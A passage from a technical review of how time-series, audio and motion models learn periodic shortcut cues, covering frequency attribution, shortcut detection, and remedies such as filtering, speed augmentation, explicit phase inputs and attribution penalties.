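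*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the simpler procedure with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a baseline and the input, and multiplies the average by the absolute difference between the input and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, this moves the main peak for the wave detector to the correct frequency, but the false peak for the averaging model remains. The paper uses the resulting maps in a training penalty, so such errors could affect what a model learns.

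The added layer performed well in tests where the answer was known. In an artificial task that required detecting certain frequencies, it assigned 94 percent of the positive relevance to those frequencies, or 80 percent when the signal was noisy. In the spoken-digit experiment, which added pink noise to recordings of "zero", the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. In the time domain, the main sign of the shortcut was some relevance at the silent beginning and end of the recording.

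The same method suggested that a heartbeat classifier relied on an unexpected cue, the average level of the signal rather than a rhythm. Frequency zero, which represents that average, had the largest score in 44.3 percent of the test recordings. Subtracting the average from each recording would test this directly.

Frequency attribution can't confirm the footfall hypothesis, because each score combines the effects of a wave's amplitude and phase. The stride frequency could score high whether the model uses the sway to recognise walking or to choose a foot. The method also scores each input channel separately, so it can't reveal a cue that depends on the timing between channels.

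### When explanations disagree

A model may use both a short event and a rhythm, but an importance map over time or frequency may show only one of them. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) explains this with occlusion, which hides part of the input and measures the change in the output. Hiding a few readings can erase a short event but barely affects a long wave, while hiding one frequency erases the wave but leaves most of the event. If the time map misses the rhythm, taking the map's Fourier transform therefore can't recover it.

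They propose a way to recognise such cases. A signal of N readings that is nonzero at Nₜ time points and N_f frequencies must satisfy

Nₜ × N_f ≥ N

For example, if a time map of 1,000 readings highlights only 20 time points and the frequency map highlights 10 frequencies, the product is 200. This is less than the number of readings, so the maps can't represent the same feature. In practice, Rezaei and colleagues use a version of this test that allows for small values outside the highlighted points.

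The test's results varied greatly with the attribution method. On artificial data containing both a short shape and a wave, DeepLIFT maps of the same network broke the rule for 76 percent of one class and none of the other. Maps from five other methods broke it for 0 to 40 percent of that first class. Another method, LIME, broke it nearly every time because it highlights only a few parts of any input, even when the model uses a long wave. Maps that obey the rule may still show different features, so the test can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out.

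Newer methods identify important frequencies by masking parts of the input's spectrum. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) applies many random masks and combines the results. *FLEXtime* divides the input into bands with conventional filters and learns which bands are enough to preserve the model's output. Few methods that explain time-series input by frequency are available in standard software. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) found only one, the method with the added Fourier layer.

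To compare methods, Brüsch and colleagues kept only the 10% of frequencies that each one ranked highest. For spoken digits, the average probability of the correct class was 0.91 with FLEXtime, 0.86 with FreqRISE and 0.60 with integrated gradients. For heart recordings, three gradient-based methods scored between 0.72 and 0.78, below the 0.81 for frequencies chosen at random. FLEXtime had some advantage because it learns to preserve the output and the researchers chose its settings to maximise this score.

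Buck and colleagues instead removed bands and checked whether those ranked highest affected the output most. Across 14 types of machine, the correlation between rank and effect was 0.884 for occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for integrated gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad. As they acknowledge, occlusion has an advantage because it also works by hiding parts of the input. Grad-CAM's correlation ranged from 0.922 for toy cars to −0.253 for toy trains, so a good average would not justify trusting it on a new type of machine.

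Importance scores can also rank frequencies well even when the effects of those frequencies are tiny. *FreqLens* (2026) describes a forecasting model that scores how much each frequency contributes to its predictions. Removing the highest-ranked frequencies changed the predictions by only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. The paper attributes this to the scale of the data and to the removal of individual frequencies, and relies on the correlation between scores and effects. But the size of the effect matters more for detecting a shortcut, because a model doesn't depend much on a rhythm if removing it leaves the forecast practically unchanged.

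### A score for planted spikes

Some methods search for shortcuts automatically. Ibarra and colleagues developed one that detects spikes at a fixed time point. They added a spike to the first reading of every training example in one class, leaving the other class and the test data unchanged. On one dataset of hand movements, this reduced a network's accuracy from 90 to 49 percent. The spike clearly affected results on 24 of the 40 datasets they tried.

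For each class, their method averages the gradient of the loss at every time point over the training examples and takes the absolute value, δₜ. The score is

max δₜ / Σ δₜ

A high score means that a single time point accounts for much of the total. With a threshold of 0.15, the method found the class with the spike in 19 of the 24 affected datasets, or 79 percent. It raised no false alarms for networks trained on the original versions of those datasets. But in networks trained with the spike, it also flagged the unaltered class in four datasets.

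This score would almost always miss a rhythm. If the gradient follows a sine wave over N readings, the largest value divided by the sum is about π/(2N). For a series of 150 readings, that is 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.15, which only a series of about ten readings or fewer could reach. If the rhythm starts at a random phase in each example, positive and negative gradients also cancel in the average. Applying the same ratio to frequencies could help, provided the method averaged the magnitudes of the gradients.

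### Recurring concepts in audio

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* presents a method for describing shortcuts in words. The method hides 100-millisecond segments of a recording to find those that most affect a classifier, then silences all but roughly the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then looks for recurring concepts in the descriptions of 30 recordings per class, and the method keeps the concepts supported by at least three of the six audio models.

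The researchers tested it on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. In training, every example of the target sound also contained its companion. The table shows the classifiers' recall, averaged over target and non-target recordings, when the target recordings did or did not contain the companion:

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Related concept found |
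|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |

Recall fell significantly without the companion in every pair except dog and clock, so the researchers counted four learned shortcuts. Their method clearly identified three of them. For birds and wind, it produced only "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the recordings to investigate.

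The target recordings with the companion were different from those without it, so some may have been harder to recognise. The researchers also trained comparison classifiers on recordings without the companions. For birds, such a classifier scored 0.845 with wind and 0.762 without it, so nearly half of the 0.176 drop in the table might reflect harder recordings. For liquid, the comparison classifier scored 0.829 in both cases, which makes the evidence for a shortcut much stronger.

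The clock was the only companion sound with an obvious regular beat, and the classifier showed no sign of depending on it. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method can detect reliance on a rhythm. A 100-millisecond segment could contain a single tick, which an audio model might recognise as a clock, but not the interval between ticks. If a classifier relied on that interval, silencing most of the recording would probably remove it, leaving nothing for an audio model to describe.

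## Remedies: what happens when the cue is removed, declared or penalised

If a model fails because it depends on a periodic cue, removing that cue from the training data or making it unreliable should reduce the failure. Each remedy therefore also tests whether the cue caused the failure. A better score doesn't always mean the problem is solved, though. The model may have switched to another cue, or the developer may have removed something useful along with the periodic cue.

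### Filtering the input

Henter and colleagues smoothed the recorded paths before training but still suspected that enough of the sway survived to mislead two of their models. A wider filter would remove more of it, but would also blur the movements that a path is supposed to control. If a person walks round a right-angled corner at 1.4 metres per second, a Gaussian filter half a second wide makes the path miss the corner by about 40 cm. If the person sets off abruptly from a standstill, the filtered speed reaches 16 percent of its final value half a second before the real start, and 84 percent half a second after it. Paths smoothed this way contain no sharp starts, so a model trained on them can't easily learn when the first foot should leave the ground.

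Filtering also can't replace the information that the rhythm provided. In the worked example from the theory section, the ripple reduced the squared error from 450 to 33 cm². If a filter removes the ripple completely, a model trained to minimise squared error can do no better than 450 cm², and the character's legs will hardly swing even on recorded paths, so the developer would at least notice the problem before an animator did.

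A classifier that relies on mains hum is easier to fix. If the rest of the recording contains good evidence for the diagnosis, filtering out the hum before training can solve the problem, because the network must then use that evidence.

### Varying the phase and speed

Developers can also leave the rhythm in but make it unreliable. For a walking model, they could add an artificial sway with a random starting phase to every training path. In the worked example, an added sway three times as strong as the real ripple would lower the model's gain from 27.8 to about 3 and raise its error from 33 to 405 cm². This would nearly stop the model from using the ripple, but it would also leave the legs barely swinging.

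Varying the speed works better when the right answer can change along with the input. Vance, Speth and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Generalization in Cross-Dataset Remote Photoplethysmography*, tried this with RPNet, the network that found heartbeats in street scenes. For each training clip, their program picked a heart rate between 40 and 180 beats a minute, then resampled a longer or shorter stretch of video to 136 frames so that it had that pulse. To turn a pulse of 70 into one of 140, for instance, it squeezed 272 frames into 136. It resampled the recorded pulse wave in the same way, so the correct output still matched the video. In a further version, the speed also drifted within each clip.

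The researchers trained on each of three collections and tested on the other two. The table shows the average error in beats a minute:

| Trained on | Tested on | Original speeds | Varied speeds | Varied and drifting speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Maths game | 13.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| PURE | Interviews | 32.4 | 24.3 | 33.6 |
| Maths game | PURE | 11.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Maths game | Interviews | 14.9 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
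| Interviews | PURE | 26.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Interviews | Maths game | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The average heart rate is 69 beats a minute in PURE, 97 in the interviews and 101 in the maths game. Networks trained at the original speeds were biased towards the heart rates in their training data. Those trained on the interviews overestimated the slow pulses in PURE by 26 on average, and varying the speed in training reduced this bias to about 1. Since Vance and colleagues changed only the training speeds, this is good evidence that the narrow range of heart rates caused most of the failure on PURE. Speth and colleagues had suggested this, but only from comparing datasets.

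The remedy failed when networks trained on the maths game were tested on the interviews. More varied speeds didn't solve the problem, and drifting speeds more than doubled the error. The two collections have similar average heart rates, so a preference for familiar rates was probably never the main problem. The predicted waves also matched the real pulse poorly in every version, with a correlation of at most 0.26.

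A fast pulse may also be inherently harder to measure. *Exploring Remote Physiological Signal Measurement under Dynamic Lighting Conditions at Night* (2025) describes networks trained and tested on the same collection, which includes many people filmed after exercise. One of them, PhysNet, had an error of 2.0 beats a minute for people at rest and 3.2 for those who had exercised. When the researchers trained it on PURE instead, the errors were 8.9 and 13.6. A lack of fast pulses in training therefore does not explain all of the difference in error between slow and fast pulses.

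Random speeds widen the range of heart rates at which a network works, but only within limits. Vance and colleagues chose 40 to 180 beats a minute because their software searches for the pulse only in that range. *FreqPhys* (2026), a newer method with the same range built in, had lower errors than a rival at all the heart rates tested. Its developers acknowledge that the available datasets contain only healthy adults with normal heart rates, so nobody knows how well such methods work for infants, athletes or people with an irregular heartbeat.

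Changing the speed of a recording also distorts its real timing. A walk played at half speed differs from a real slow walk, because a slow walker's body still falls at the usual rate. Randomly stretching dance music, as Sturm proposed, would stop a classifier from using tempo even in competitions, where tempo is a legitimate cue.

Developers can also vary the rhythm when they train forecasting models. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) describes a model trained on groups of related examples. The training program distorts all the series in a group in the same way, for instance by adding a seasonal pattern or warping the time axis, and changes the distortion for the next group. A seasonal pattern memorised from earlier data is then little help, so the model has to infer the current one from the examples.

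A model can also rely too little on periodic patterns. Early in training, *Baguan-TS* (2026), another forecasting model, predicted smooth trends and left out regular spikes, although identical spikes were clearly visible in its context. The spikes returned only after a change to the training. In patient monitoring or forecasts of demand surges, such spikes may be what the user most needs to know about.

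### Giving the model the phase

Animation researchers had found another way round the problem before the MoGlow study, which was to give the model the phase openly. Holden and colleagues did this in 2017 with the phase-functioned neural network. As *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skeleton-Based Human Animation* (2021) explains, they defined the phase by the alternating contacts of the feet and used it to generate the network's weights at every frame. *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge* (2020) describes the weights as a blend of several expert networks:

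W(φ) = α₁(φ)W₁ + α₂(φ)W₂ + …

Here φ is the phase, each W is the set of weights of one expert, and each α sets how much that expert contributes. A plain network that receives the phase as one input among many can learn to give it little influence. In a phase-functioned network, the phase affects every weight, so the network can use different weights for a left step and a right step and is less likely to average the two.

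According to Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Character Control*, the network also predicts the character's phase. It therefore tracks timing itself and doesn't need a trace of footsteps in the path. But the developers must label foot contacts in the training data, and a single phase makes sense only for movements that repeat. Later work loosened this restriction. In 2020, Starke and colleagues gave each bone its own phase, and in 2022 they used a network to extract several phases from full-body motion.

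Once the phase is an explicit input, researchers can measure how much a model depends on it. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) does this for a robot trained to trot and bound. The phase accounted for 28 percent of the inputs' total importance in trotting and 38 percent in bounding, more than any kind of sensor reading. Its importance peaked twice per gait cycle, around when feet landed or lifted off. Without the phase, the robot failed to learn a cyclic movement.

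*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) reports that a two-legged robot learned to move without a phase signal, but shuffled its feet rapidly. Its developers had also switched off the training rewards for correct leg positions and foot contacts, so the missing phase may not have been the only cause of the shuffling. They found that the robot could use reference poses instead of the phase, since both contain the same information.

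### Motion from a schedule of footsteps

*StepControl* (Jang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete version of this idea, because it makes footsteps the user's main instruction. It generates human motion from a schedule that marks, for each frame, whether the left and right feet are on the ground. The user supplies no path, so the model generates one, along with the speed and the movements of the rest of the body. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. It always receives ten past frames and the schedule for the next 20 frames (one second), so it can prepare for a footstep before it happens.

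Jang and colleagues note that models often ignore foot contacts if developers simply add them to the other inputs. They therefore expanded the two contact values per frame into nine, which also mark landings, lift-offs and changes of state, and gave the network a separate route for reading them. The expansion made a large difference even though it added no information about the footsteps, since eight of the nine values follow directly from the schedule and the last only marks whether the data are valid.

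The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and extra landings and lift-offs. The score was 21.8 percent with the two raw values and 39.6 percent with all nine. The test is strict, since an event that is one frame (a twentieth of a second) early or late counts as a miss. Over 20 seconds of motion, StepControl scored 42.3 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for DART and 16.0 percent for ARDY. Neither of those two models was designed to follow such schedules, so the researchers had to adapt them.

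StepControl also responded to schedules that they had edited:

| Edited schedule | DART | ARDY | StepControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster or slower steps | 9.1% | 16.4% | 33.6% |
| Two-second pause while walking | 21.1% | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Limp | 6.6% | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Jumps with both feet | 16.4% | 12.8% | 45.1% |

A pause in the schedule is an instruction to stand still, so the model has something to follow even when the rhythm stops. This remedy gives the user control of the cue, but the model still depends on footsteps, and a person, a sensor or another program has to supply the schedule.

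The method makes the motion less realistic. In the limping test, feet that should have been on the ground moved by an average of 27.5 mm per frame, or 55 cm per second, compared with 6.2 mm per frame for DART and 7.5 mm for ARDY, which both use extra steps to hold the feet in place. A simple correction roughly halved StepControl's foot sliding in ordinary 20-second sequences. Unfamiliar patterns such as hopping on one foot remained difficult.

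### When a contact signal becomes a shortcut

A model can also learn misleading patterns when its footstep data come from sensors. *Step2Motion* (Ponton, Alvarado and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed people's movements from insoles that measure pressure at 16 points under each foot, as well as the foot's acceleration and rotation. One network estimated the body's poses, and another estimated how far the person had travelled.

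The pressure readings made the distance network less accurate. On the researchers' own varied recordings, the average position error was 6.4 m without pressure and 10.1 m with it. In an outdoor test, a person jogged 60 m and ended at the starting point. The network's final position was off by 0.75 m without pressure and 3.25 m with it. A network that received only pressure predicted no movement.

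Ponton and colleagues think the network memorised particular pressure patterns from its training data. Pressure made almost no difference on an older, less varied dataset of mostly ordinary walking and jogging, where errors were 0.94 m with it and 0.97 m without. The harm appeared when the movements were more varied, which is consistent with the network having learned a shortcut. The researchers also suggest that more training data might make the pressure readings useful.

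Pressure was still useful for the poses. A squatting person's feet stay still, so acceleration provides little information and the pressure under the feet is the main source. The same signal can therefore be good evidence for one output and misleading for another in the same system.

### Penalising the cue

Developers can also leave the input unchanged and penalise the model for using part of it. Kraus and colleagues took this approach in Right on Time, which they tested on data from a real factory machine and on datasets with planted cues.

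The machine was a high-speed press that punches and shapes sheet metal. A force sensor recorded each stroke, and the task was to predict whether the part was defective. The researchers created defects by changing the stiffness of the springs that hold the metal in place, which made the parts tear. They made 2,264 recordings of normal and defective runs at six speeds from 80 to 225 strokes a minute.

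In the training data for the main test, speed was deliberately paired with quality. Normal runs were at 80, 100 and 150 strokes a minute, and defective ones at 175, 200 and 225. The test data reversed this pairing, so a model that used only speed would have got every answer wrong.

Each recording covers a single stroke, and the researchers had resampled them all to 4,096 readings, so the data no longer showed the rhythm of the press or how long a stroke took. But a faster press changes the friction and the impact on the metal, and this altered the force curve in four places. A machine's frequency can therefore leave a trace even after preprocessing has removed the repetition.

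A convolutional network trained in the usual way had a test accuracy of 66 percent. A network relying on speed alone would have scored zero, so this one must have learned something about the defects as well. An attribution map showed that it concentrated on the middle two of the four places where speed affects the curve. When Kraus and colleagues penalised its use of those two, accuracy rose to 78 percent, but the network still used other parts of the curve that change with speed. Penalising all four raised accuracy to 82 percent. A network trained on normal and defective runs at the same speeds reached 95 percent, though on a different set of test recordings.

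### How the penalty works

A person first marks the parts of the input that the model shouldn't use. During training, the program calculates an attribution score eₜ for each reading and adds up the scores in the marked parts:

L_time = average over examples of Σₜ (aₜeₜ)²

Here aₜ is 1 for a marked reading and 0 for any other. For a cue that runs through the whole recording, there is nothing useful to mark in time. The program therefore takes the Fourier transform ê of the scores, and the person marks frequencies instead:

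L_freq = average over examples of Σₖ [(bₖ Re êₖ)² + (cₖ Im êₖ)²]

The real and imaginary parts together describe the strength and phase of each frequency, and b and c are their marks. The total loss is

L = L_answer + λ₁L_time + λ₂L_freq

where L_answer is the ordinary error and the two λ values set the strength of the penalties. Frequency scores calculated this way can put a rhythm at the wrong frequency, as the detection section explained, so the method depends on an imperfect guide. The results on the press involved only marks in time.

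### Results with planted cues

To test the frequency penalty, Kraus and colleagues added a faint sine wave to every training recording, with a different frequency for each class. The test recordings had no such wave. They used two networks, the convolutional one and OFA, which adapts a pretrained language model to time series. The table shows the test accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Convolutional: with cue | With penalty | Without cue | OFA: with cue | With penalty | Without cue |
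|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 87 | 90 | 99 | 72 | 98 | 98 |
| FordA | 73 | 83 | 91 | 65 | 85 | 87 |
| FordB | 60 | 65 | 76 | 56 | 64 | 70 |
| Sleep | 27 | 45 | 62 | 24 | 49 | 64 |

The penalty helped in all eight cases, but only OFA on Fault Detection A fully recovered. When the sine wave instead replaced part of each recording, marking the time span it replaced usually helped more. For example, OFA's accuracy on FordA rose from 50 to 85 percent.

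To test how forecasting models cope when a rhythm disappears, the researchers added a sharp impulse at regular intervals throughout the training data, including the values to be predicted, and left it out of the test data. On measurements from an electricity transformer, the penalty reduced the squared error of a model called TiDE from 0.69 to 0.49, close to the 0.47 it achieved without the added impulses. On weather data, the penalty also reduced the errors of three models, but they were still two to seven times as large as without the impulses.

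They also planted another kind of cue by copying future values into the input of some training examples, so those inputs contained the answer. On energy data, the penalty cut TiDE's error from 1.19 to 0.52, which was still twice the error without the cue.

One experiment added two cues to the Sleep recordings, a sine wave in one part and another throughout. With no penalty, the convolutional network's accuracy was 10 percent. Penalising only the local cue raised it to 24 percent, penalising only the recording-wide cue lowered it to 4 percent, and penalising both raised it to 48 percent. When only one cue was penalised, the network mostly shifted its dependence to the other.

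### Finding and marking the cue

A penalty can help only if someone has noticed the rhythm. For the press, an expert who understood the friction marked the affected places. In the experiments with planted cues, the program could mark the cue exactly, because the researchers had put it there. A detector could in principle replace the expert, but the gradient score that Ibarra and colleagues developed for single time points would almost always miss a rhythm.

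The marking need not take long, because the same marks often apply to many recordings, and marking 5 percent of the training examples gave the convolutional network most of the benefit. Performance dropped only slightly when 10 percent of the marks were random.

In the planted experiments, Kraus and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty with validation data that didn't contain the cue. Validation on contaminated data favours models that use the cue, so a developer with no clean data would have the same problem as with the specialised algorithms on Spurious-Fourier. The researchers also tried simply stopping the training as soon as accuracy on the clean data no longer improved. This worked nearly as well as the penalty for the convolutional network with the local cue in Fault Detection A, at 91 compared with 93 percent, but it usually did much worse.

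Applying the method to a walking model would take further work. Kraus and colleagues tested it only on single-variable series, while a path has three variables. People also walk at different paces, so the marked frequency would have to change from clip to clip. If the penalty succeeded, a squared-error model would again have no way to choose between left and right.

### Models that can give several answers

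The remaining remedy is to have the model sample from a learned distribution of possible poses. It can then pick a left or a right step at random instead of averaging the two, so losing the cue should do less damage.

*Step2Motion* provides some support for this. Networks that predicted poses directly from the insole readings produced either jittery or overly smooth movements, including a jump that was too low. Ponton and colleagues' diffusion model kept the height of the jump. However, they predicted distance travelled by ordinary regression, because a set of acceleration readings usually fits only one distance. When the diffusion model predicted distance along with the poses, the position error rose from 6.4 to 14.7 m.

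MoGlow lost little quality on synthetic paths, which also fits the argument. But the version without data dropout was probabilistic too, and its rating fell from 3.66 to 2.1, probably because it relied too heavily on its own past motion.

Chen and colleagues compared character controllers on motion capture of 100 walking styles, measuring how far the feet slid while near the ground. Their own diffusion model, which receives no phase, had the lowest sliding score, 0.685. Two deterministic models that use phase scored 0.764 and 0.872. MoGlow, a probabilistic model, scored worst at 1.317, possibly because it wasn't designed for the task. The researchers had added a style label to its inputs, and it produced the requested style only 5 percent of the time.

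The rest of the design mattered as much as the random output. When Chen and colleagues replaced the transformer in their diffusion model with a simpler network, foot sliding rose to 0.923, worse than both deterministic models with phase. Combining all the control inputs into one, instead of feeding each to the network separately, also increased foot sliding, to 0.846, and made the character follow its path less closely.

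Their model also needed a way to depart from its past motion. During training, they hid the past poses 15 percent of the time, which later let them reduce the influence of those poses whenever the user asked for a new style. The character then changed style in 94 percent of attempts, compared with only 9 percent when they applied the same technique to the style label instead. One of the deterministic models with phase succeeded in 76 percent of attempts in the same test, and it produced less foot sliding than the diffusion model (0.418 compared with 0.627).
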